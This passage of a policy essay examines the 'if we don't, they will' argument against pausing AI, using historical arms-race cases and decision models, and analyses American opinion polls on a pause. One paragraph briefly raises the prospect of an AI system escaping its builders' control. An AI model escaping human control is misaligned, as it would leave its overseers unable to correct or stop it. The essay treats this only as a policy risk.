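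Amodei's proposal to widen the American lead could help or hurt. Tighter chip controls would make China less able to finish a dangerous system during a pause, whatever its intentions. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, raising the leader's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.9 also brings harmony closer if both sides think C is about 4. But if they think C is about 3, the same change moves them from a trust game, where China would pause if it expected America to, to subversion, where China would use an American pause to catch up.

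## Earlier cases of "if we don't, they will"

Americans have made the same kind of prediction about earlier rivals and weapons. In the four cases below, later evidence showed what the rival had been doing.

### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Many of the physicists who pressed for an American bomb had fled Hitler and knew how good their former colleagues were. In 1941 Roosevelt made the bomb a top priority.

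But Germany was not racing to build a bomb. In 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists continued a much smaller effort to build a reactor. The Allied Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the advancing armies to search for German nuclear work. In November 1944 the team found papers that a German physicist had left in Strasbourg, which showed how small the German effort was. In April 1945 it found the last German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch.

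McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that a "false fear" had spurred Roosevelt's decision to build the bomb. The decision may still have been right. Someone who gave Hitler even a 10 percent chance of getting the bomb first had a good reason to build one. The Strasbourg papers removed that reason, but the project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because of Germany, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, and almost nobody followed him.

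### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The agencies were estimating what Soviet industry could make, because nobody had counted any missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the overestimate by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

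President Eisenhower doubted the worst forecasts but still enlarged the American missile programs. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960 and asked Congress for more missiles soon after taking office. In September 1961, American intelligence analysts used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, and later evidence suggests there were only about four. The United States already had several dozen such missiles, so the gap was in its favor.

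Several of those who gained from the error had helped to spread it. Kennedy won a very close election. The Air Force, whose forecasts had been the highest, got a larger missile force, and its contractors got the orders. Khrushchev had a reputation for strength until 1961, and losing it may be one reason he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba a year later. The American buildup continued after the gap was disproved, as the atomic bomb project had continued after the German threat ended, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

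In this case the rival really was building the weapon, and the forecasters were wrong about how fast.

### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and that nuclear weapons would deter biological attacks on Americans. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention that banned developing or possessing biological weapons but did not provide for inspections.

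The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that made drugs and vaccines as a cover. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not grasp the scale of the program until Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

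This case supports the argument, because the Soviets carried on after America stopped in 1969, despite America's example and a signed treaty. Soviet scientists had their own version of the argument. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he had long believed that the Americans were cheating too.

It is less clear that stopping harmed the United States. The Soviet Union never used these weapons against it, and the Soviet program's known victims were Soviet citizens. But if the two countries had gone to war, the outcome might have been different because only the Soviet Union had such weapons.

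### The hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that this would take four or five years, and it took four years and six weeks. But Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the two American nuclear weapons laboratories, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most officials had forgotten the prediction or never heard it, and they were shocked.

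Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super," which nobody yet knew how to make. An atomic bomb would ignite a mass of deuterium, a form of hydrogen, releasing up to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, consulted its scientific advisers. The General Advisory Committee (1949), under J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield. But all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the Super, a hydrogen bomb, even though they thought it had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years.

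Six of the eight wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it. They argued that a bomb with no limit on its size could become "a weapon of genocide." They thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would build one within a decade even if the United States did not. If the Soviets did, they argued, an American program would not have deterred them, and the United States could retaliate about as effectively with the atomic bombs it already had. In the model's terms, they accepted that q might be high and argued that W was low.

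The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but preferred a mutual pause, with Truman inviting other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to build it. The pledge would need no inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test from a distance. If a country broke it, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

The five commissioners split three to two against the Super. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, set out their views in a letter to Truman (1949). Henry Smyth, one of the three, pointed out that a decision to wait is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The two in the minority, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly first and build the bomb if that failed.

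Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, made the strongest case for building the Super. In a long letter to Truman, he argued that its opponents contradicted themselves. He said there was no reason to single out the Super if atomic bombs could do the same job, and that it would be decisive in war if they could not. By his figures, one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would do the work of 143 atomic bombs. He dismissed a Soviet promise as "a mere paper pledge." He accepted that a full test would be hard to miss, but saw little use in detecting one if the Soviets were by then too far ahead to catch, which is still a good objection to a conditional pause.

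The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) made the full "if we don't, they will" argument to the secretary of defense. They said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, which in effect set W at 1. They added, in a passage Bundy quotes, that American restraint "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere."

Truman met his three advisers about the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950. According to Bundy's account, he asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said, "In that case, we have no choice." The meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman apparently did not ask when the Soviets would succeed or what they could do with a short lead. Nobody presented the Fermi–Rabi proposal to him as an option.

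Truman said publicly only that work on all atomic weapons would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb.

### What the Soviets were doing

Soviet scientists had been studying the hydrogen bomb since 1945, at first because spies reported that Americans were working on it. In 1948, after the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over more detailed plans, the Soviet government ordered a study of whether one was feasible. German Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, writes in *The Race Accelerates* that Soviet leaders made no further decision until Truman's announcement. Four days later a committee met to discuss the bomb, and on February 26 the government ordered its development.

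The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the Americans started this race. Soviet scientists had already recommended a larger program by mid-1949, and the country had only just tested its first atomic bomb. The American Institute of Physics history *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* notes that Soviet leaders needed no persuading. They would probably have gone ahead eventually, though perhaps not in February 1950.

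| Date | Country | Test | Energy, in TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | United States | Mike, the first true hydrogen bomb design, using liquid fuel | 10 million tons |
| August 12, 1953 | Soviet Union | "Layer Cake," a smaller bomb partly powered by fusion | about 400,000 tons |
| March 1, 1954 | United States | Bravo, a design that an aircraft could easily carry | 15 million tons |
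| November 22, 1955 | Soviet Union | The first Soviet bomb comparable to Mike and Bravo | over 1 million tons |

*Sakharov's H-bomb*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1990), puts the Soviets three years behind the United States when comparable hydrogen bomb designs are compared. People often said the gap was less than ten months because they counted the Soviet test of 1953 as a hydrogen bomb, but that bomb was slightly less powerful than an American atomic bomb tested in 1952 that had no fusion fuel.

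### York's alternative histories

York described two versions of what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. In both, he assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and that the United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs.

In the most likely scenario, the Soviets test their Layer Cake in August 1953, as they really did. The Americans detect it and begin a crash program. Without the Mike test, the Soviets don't know that a much better design exists and have no fallout to study. They test a true hydrogen bomb only in 1957 or 1958, well after the Americans.

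In the worst plausible scenario, the Soviets succeed in November 1955, as they did in reality. If the American crash program takes as long as the real one did, it succeeds about five months later, in April 1956. York thought it would probably be faster because computers had improved and related research would have continued, so the Americans might even finish first, in September 1955.

Neither side would gain much from being a few months ahead, because going from a first test to a large stockpile usually takes several years, and the United States could produce weapons faster. In the meantime, the country would have many atomic bombs, including a design as powerful as 500,000 tons of TNT. York concluded that the fear of disaster was "almost surely wrong." He also saw a small chance of a great benefit, because if the weapon had arrived a few years later, Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were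 more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, might have agreed to limit it.

Strauss, by contrast, had argued that the Soviets would not have given the United States time to catch up. Bundy called this "almost surely nonsense," but he did not fully accept York's conclusion either. He found it persuasive technically but not politically, because any president who had held back would have suffered terribly when the Soviets appeared to break through. He thought Truman made the right choice between the two options he was given. But he complained that nobody had explored a third, a mutual ban on testing hydrogen bombs based on the Fermi–Rabi idea, though he did not claim that Stalin would have agreed to it.

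York's most likely case depends on how the Soviets found the better design. Goncharov reports that Bravo convinced them that an effective design existed, and that they worked it out in March and April 1954. That would support York's view that American tests sped them up. But the historian Gennady Gorelik, in Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, finds no evidence that anyone in the Soviet project concluded this from Bravo. He thinks the physicist Andrei Sakharov had the idea independently, after the older designs reached a dead end. If so, American restraint might have delayed the Soviets very little, and the most likely outcome was closer to York's worst case.

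The outcome could also have been worse than York's worst case, which assumed that Americans starting in 1953 would find the right design about as quickly as Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam did in 1951. Hans Bethe, who also worked on the bomb, called that discovery "a stroke of genius," so it might have taken longer. But Teller himself thought that colleagues such as Bethe and Fermi could have made it if they had tried.

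Even after a delay of a year or two, the United States would have had a large atomic arsenal, and the Soviet Union would have been only starting to build hydrogen bombs. These objections therefore weaken York's dates more than his main conclusion. The people who predicted that the Soviets would build a hydrogen bomb were right, but they were probably wrong that waiting would be disastrous.

### How far the cases support a pause

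Americans misjudged their rivals' progress in both directions. They overestimated the German bomb and the Soviet missile force, and underestimated the Soviet biological program. The Soviets also built an atomic bomb sooner than most officials expected. In late 1949 McMahon warned that Stalin might have the Super within three years or less, while the General Advisory Committee doubted that he would have it within ten. The Soviets took six years.

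The cases are more encouraging about the danger of waiting. Germany had no atomic bomb, and the Soviet missile force was tiny. The United States gave up biological weapons, and no attack followed. If York is right, it could also have safely waited to develop the hydrogen bomb. But in the three Cold War cases it already had nuclear weapons to fall back on, so restraint was less risky than giving up its only defense would have been.

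We cannot tell from four cases how often waiting is safe. That would require a list of every time a government faced this argument, including the many forgotten ones, and these four are here because they are famous. Dramatic mistakes tend to become famous, so false alarms probably look more common than they are. Three of the cases also involve the same two countries during the same conflict, so they are not independent. Even four randomly chosen cases would prove little, because if waiting were disastrous half the time, all four would still turn out harmless one time in 16.

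### Where AI differs

York could be relaxed about a short Soviet lead because a hydrogen bomb test was hard to hide and a stockpile took years to build. A company can train a dangerous AI system without an explosion revealing it. Inspectors might detect the largest training runs but could miss better algorithms. Once the system exists, its owner can run many copies almost immediately. If AI also speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it did in 1955. In these respects, waiting is riskier with AI than it was with the hydrogen bomb.

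But AI could also be more dangerous to its own builder. Rendall and colleagues point out that earlier arms races threatened a country with being overtaken or drawn into war, and that AI adds the danger of losing control of what the country has built. Sverdlovsk is a small precedent, since the Soviet weapon killed Soviet citizens. But a hydrogen bomb does not choose its own targets, and an American arsenal could at least deter a Soviet one, whereas a second AI system that nobody controls would deter nothing. Matching a rival that was certain to go ahead therefore made more sense in 1950 than it would with an AI system that might escape control.

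Private companies lead the work on AI, whereas the government ran the American hydrogen bomb program, so Truman could decide for all of it. A president who wanted to pause AI would need the companies' agreement or the legal authority to compel them. Officials also depend on the companies for much of what they know about the technology. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The Air Force's missile forecasts fit that description.

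In 1958 nobody in Washington could count Soviet missiles, but Chinese companies now release many of their AI models. American estimates of the released models should therefore be much better than the forecasts behind the missile gap. For models that Chinese companies don't release, Americans may be guessing almost as much as they were in 1958.

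## Whether the framing changes beliefs or values

Some people may oppose an American pause because they think China would probably keep developing AI during it. Others may doubt this but think a Chinese lead would be so terrible that even a moderate chance of it is too much. The race framing could change how likely people think a Chinese lead is or how bad they think it would be, and the resulting opposition would look the same.

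### What a choice can't reveal

Suppose Ann and Ben both reject a pause. The table shows how each sees the pause, considering only whether China builds the dangerous system in the meantime. Each uses their own units of value.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that China builds the system during a pause | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Loss from pausing if China builds it | 5 | 7 |
| Gain from pausing if China doesn't | 10 | 6 |
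| Loss times its probability | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Gain times its probability | 3 | 3 |

For both Ann and Ben, a pause does more harm than good on average, by half a unit. If a shorter pause halved the loss and kept two-thirds of the gain, each would favor it by a quarter of a unit. Their choices depend only on the products in the last two rows, so they would give a pollster the same answer about any policy that changes losses and gains in the same proportions for both of them.

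But they have different reasons. Ann rejects a pause because she expects China to carry on, even though she thinks the gain if China stopped would be twice the loss if it didn't. Ben thinks China is as likely to stop as to carry on, and he rejects a pause because he thinks the loss would be larger than the gain.

This is an example of a general problem. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that if a person's choices among gambles follow certain rules, only one set of probabilities fits those choices. He assumed that a prize is worth the same whatever else happens. If its worth depends on the state of the world, economists call this *state-dependent utility*. Karni and Schmeidler extended Savage's framework to such cases in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* and found that more than one set of probabilities could fit the same choices.

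Asking people to bet does not separate their beliefs from their values. Suppose someone thinks it 80 percent likely that China will build the system, but expects a dollar to be worth only a quarter as much to them if it does. They should pay at most $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if China builds it. The same limit applies to someone who thinks it 50 percent likely and values money equally either way. A bet on human extinction is even less useful because nobody could collect the winnings.

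*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) proposes a way to work out a person's beliefs and values together. It also considers what the person would choose if the probabilities were some stated, hypothetical numbers, and requires those choices to be consistent with the person's actual ones. If Ann and Ben both suppose that China has only a 50 percent chance of building the system, Ann's expected loss from a pause is 2.5 and her expected gain is 5, so she supports it, but Ben still opposes it. Because they are using the same probability, their different answers must come from different values.

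People don't have to live with the consequences of their answers to hypothetical questions, so economists often prefer to study real choices. But real choices can't settle whether the framing changes beliefs or values.

### Questions that separate the two

The model helps show what we could learn from other hypothetical questions. Suppose Ann sees second place as a moderate loss (W = 0.3), Ben sees it as a total loss (W = 1), and both think a catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 4). With the risks used earlier, they would answer as follows.

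| Would you support a pause... | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| as things stand? | no | no |
| if China had verifiably stopped? | yes | yes |
| if China's developers were just as careful? | yes | no |
| if a friendly democracy held second place? | no | yes |

If China had verifiably stopped, q would be 0 and both Ann and Ben would support a pause, so their objection depends on q. But Ben never thought q was especially high. A pollster would learn more by asking how high q would have to be before they opposed a pause. Ann's limit is about 56 percent and Ben's is about 43 percent, and the pollster can compare these with their actual estimates of q. Someone who would oppose a pause even if China had stopped has some other objection. They might doubt that AI is dangerous, be unwilling to wait for its benefits, or distrust the inspectors.

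If Chinese developers were equally careful, the risk of catastrophe if China builds the system during a pause (c) would fall from 0.20 to 0.15. Ann would change her mind because a pause would no longer make catastrophe more likely, but Ben would not, because a careful Chinese laboratory could still put China ahead.

The question about a friendly democracy brings W close to 0. Ben changes his mind because he would accept a Japanese lead. Ann still says no because she thinks a careless system is likely to appear during the pause, whoever builds it. The pollster has to state that the Japanese developers would be as careless as the Chinese ones, because many people would otherwise assume that an ally was more careful, and their answers would reflect c as well as W.

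A pollster could also ask what risk of catastrophe someone would accept to avoid a Chinese lead. The answer gives W / (1 + C), which is 20 percent for Ben and 6 percent for Ann, but it doesn't give W or C separately. Someone with a W of 0.3 and a C of 0.5 would also accept 20 percent, because they dread a Chinese lead less than Ben does but also think catastrophe would be less bad. The question is therefore useful mainly after another one has established W.

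Public statements sometimes contain partial answers. In his podcast interview, JD Vance said only that China *might* not pause too, but he described the result as enslavement. That sounds more like Ben than Ann, though a podcast answer isn't a careful estimate.

### How values can leak into beliefs

These questions work best if people's estimates of q don't depend on how much they dread a Chinese lead. *Motivated reasoning* could make them depend on it. The term means reaching a conclusion because one wants or needs it, often by looking harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence. Someone who dreads a Chinese lead might want a reason never to slow down, and so might accept every report of a Chinese breakthrough and question every report of a Chinese delay. Their high W would then be part of the reason their q is high.

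People may have motives other than fear of China for believing that it would or wouldn't pause. An executive whose company would lose money in a pause has a reason to find "China will" convincing. Someone terrified of losing control of AI has a reason to believe that Beijing would stop, because otherwise a pause looks hopeless. A vivid story could also make an outcome seem more likely to someone with no motive to believe it, as the added detail about Poland did for the forecasters in Istanbul.

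People can also confuse caution with prediction. A defense planner may say "we have to assume that China will continue" as a decision about how to prepare, which is sensible if being wrong would do great harm. It is not an estimate of how likely China is to continue. Someone with a W of 1, a C of 10 and a real estimate of 0.5 for q should support a pause, by the thresholds given earlier. If they raise q to 0.7 to be on the safe side, they will oppose it, because they have counted their fear of coming second twice, once in W and again in q.

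Researchers could test whether people's values affect their beliefs about what China would do. They could give half of a sample a description of life under Chinese-run surveillance, with no information about what China can build or plans to build, and then ask everyone how likely China would be to continue developing AI during an American pause. Higher estimates from the people who read the description would show that values had this effect. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

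*What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, offers a hint because it asked about both a belief and a value. Asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, 36 percent said China, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said they were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. This is nearly the reverse of what the benchmarks show. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead.

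If dread of second place made people think China was ahead, the groups that care most about leading should say so most often. But they say so less often:

| | China is more advanced | US leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 30% | 54% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 43% | 34% |
| Men | 31% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 36% |

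So the partisan difference over American leadership doesn't come from Republicans thinking that China is winning. Values could still affect beliefs if people who want their country to lead prefer to think that it does. A belief about who is ahead today is also not an estimate of q.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey relevant to where W comes from. That spring, 2,000 Americans rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI and how concerned they would be if China became the leader. On importance, 37 percent chose 10, and on concern, 38 percent did. People who said they were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, after allowing for sex, education and age, but they were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead.

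RAND infers that the worry comes from general views about China rather than from fears about AI. If so, many people's W was formed in older disputes, and no evidence about AI will change it much. This is plausible but uncertain, because people who know little about AI could still have picked up specific fears about it from the news. Neither this survey nor Pew's asked about a pause.

### Experiments on the China message

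Surveys taken once can't show what the framing does to people. For that, researchers need to show the message to some people and not to others, choosing them at random. The best-known attempt is old. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a survey of 2,000 American adults by the polling company YouGov in June 2018. Some respondents read one of three short news articles:

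- a nationalist one, in which a senior security official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- one in which Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war
- one with the same warning about war, in which Stephen Hawking appealed to the common good of humanity

Everyone then said whether they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

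Neither the nationalist article nor Hawking's made a detectable difference to either answer. Only Musk's warning had an effect, reducing support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe put the reduction at 27 percent in the body of their report but call it slight in the summary. Since Hawking's article contained much the same warning and had no detectable effect, the reduction may be due to the speaker or to chance.

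Every respondent, including those who read no article, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The experiment therefore tested whether a nationalist message adds anything for people who have already met the race framing, and its results don't rule out an effect of the framing itself. It also concerned military spending in 2018, years before most people had used a chatbot. But it found that many people don't see investment and cooperation as alternatives. The correlation between agreement with the two was only -0.05, where -1 would mean that agreement with one always went with disagreement with the other.

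A conservative poll found a much larger shift, though it had no control group. *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), by America's New Majority Project, surveyed 2,000 registered voters that May in partnership with Newt Gingrich's company, Gingrich 360. Voters said whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or limited its development. They then answered two questions about China before answering the original question again.

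| | Before the China questions | After |
|---|---|---|
| As quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| Limits on development | 66% | 50% |
| Don't know | 15% | 17% |

For the first of the two questions in between, respondents were told that slowing AI in the United States could lead to China and its Communist Party becoming the world leader. Asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43 percent chose a Chinese lead and 36 percent chose rapid development at home. The second question was how much they trusted the party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, and 74 percent had no trust at all.

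This shift of 14 points toward speed is the closest thing to a measurement of the argument's effect on the public, but it can't show how the argument worked. The question about safety prompted people to consider how bad a Chinese lead would be, and also stated that a slowdown could cause one. The question about trust prompted them to consider that China would cheat. The poll may therefore have raised W, q or both. Or it may have changed neither and only reminded people of a consideration they had forgotten, in which case the effect might fade within days. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the pollster wanted. A control group that answered the same question twice, without the China questions, would have helped to measure this.

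Even the answers about trust are ambiguous. Someone who answers "no trust" may expect China to cheat, or may be expressing dislike. Asking for a probability would have been clearer.

Newer experiments have varied things other than this framing. *Governing Artificial Intelligence (2026)* showed people in seven countries, including China, proposed AI regulations with randomly varied features. Respondents generally preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. This suggests the public would like the idea of an agreement, but respondents did not have to choose between an agreement and a Chinese lead.

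### Polls that build in the trade-off

Several American polls ask people to choose between caution and competition, and more respondents usually choose caution. TIME reported on a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that favors slower development. In that poll, 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

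The poll's wording helped the careful approach by describing it as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which gave people who feared China a reason to choose it too. In another question, 50 percent wanted the United States to use its lead, through safety restrictions and testing requirements, to stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23 percent wanted to build it as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. But the first option assumes that the United States could stop China, which is much of what people disagree about.

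In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) describes a more direct test by the polling company Change Research. In April 2026, most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed preferred stricter rules even if these might cede the lead in AI to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In another Change Research survey a year earlier, a majority had also wanted to preserve America's lead and slow China down.

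Swartz concludes that voters hold both priorities but choose safety when they have to. Another possible explanation is that many voters didn't believe the warning. Someone who thinks stricter rules would do the country no harm can choose them while caring a great deal about the lead. Although the question states a trade-off, respondents still judge for themselves how likely it is, so the answer again depends on a belief multiplied by a value.

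A poll that doesn't force a choice avoids this problem. In late September 2026, just after Trump had rejected a slowdown, the polling center AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). This suggests that a Chinese lead is not the public's main worry about AI, but it doesn't show what people would give up to avoid one.

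### Support for a pause

Most of these questions are about rules or speed, and a person can want both strict testing and continued development. Polls about an actual pause give very different results depending on the alternative. In June 2026, AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters about temporarily banning AI more powerful than today's until further research had proved it safe. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives these results:

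| Choice | Ban | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or required safety measures | 21% | 66% | 13% |

At least 42 percent of these voters must have preferred a ban to no regulation but not to safety measures. An advocate of a pause could quote the first row as strong support, and an opponent could quote the second as strong opposition. Neither question mentioned China, so the 66 percent who chose safety measures may not have been thinking about a race.

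When AIPI asked about developing shared safety standards with other countries, the question included the objection that adversaries like China would continue without restrictions. Even so, 55 percent supported the idea and 26 percent opposed it. In the same poll, 71 percent put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate. So people can hear the argument and want America to stay ahead, and still support cooperation.

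Older polls also found support for a pause. After the 2023 letter calling for one, YouGov found between 58 and 61 percent of Americans in favor, depending on the wording, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found 51 percent when it described the signatories as "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000. But the letter addressed all AI laboratories, so supporters may have imagined that Chinese ones would stop too. The Chinese students in Jamestown's own survey were less supportive of a pause than the Americans in either poll.

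People can also find an objection to a policy convincing and still support the policy. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults arguments for and against requiring AI programs to pass tests before anyone uses them for important decisions. The government, or an independent body it had verified, would run the tests. Sixty percent found it convincing that so much caution would hurt innovation, yet 79 percent favored the tests. Many people may likewise think "China will" is a good point and still support a pause, so a poll on whether the argument is convincing would not show how many people oppose one.

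### The people who decide

None of these polls covers the officials who would decide on a pause, and the evidence about those officials is anecdotal. Amadori and colleagues quote an Axios column about private conversations with President Biden's senior advisers. According to the column, the advisers worried about misinformation and lost jobs but judged every risk by whether taking it would help keep China from getting ahead. The columnists summarized this attitude as "Nothing else matters." Taken literally, this is a statement about values, but people also talk this way when they think defeat is likely, and the summary is the columnists' own.

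Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If mentioning China helps any proposal, it probably doesn't do so by giving officials new evidence about what China will do. It may make them think about how much they would hate to lose. Or they may fear looking weak, which has little to do with q or W. An official who privately thinks a pause would be safe may still oppose it because political rivals would blame them for any Chinese success. Bundy said a president who held back on the hydrogen bomb would have faced the same kind of blame from rivals.

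The AP-NORC results suggest that voters might be more forgiving than such officials expect, though opinion could change quickly after a Chinese breakthrough. For now, officials rarely have to say which part of the argument persuades them. When House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium in September 2026, nobody seems to have asked him whether he would still rule one out if inspectors had confirmed that China had stopped.
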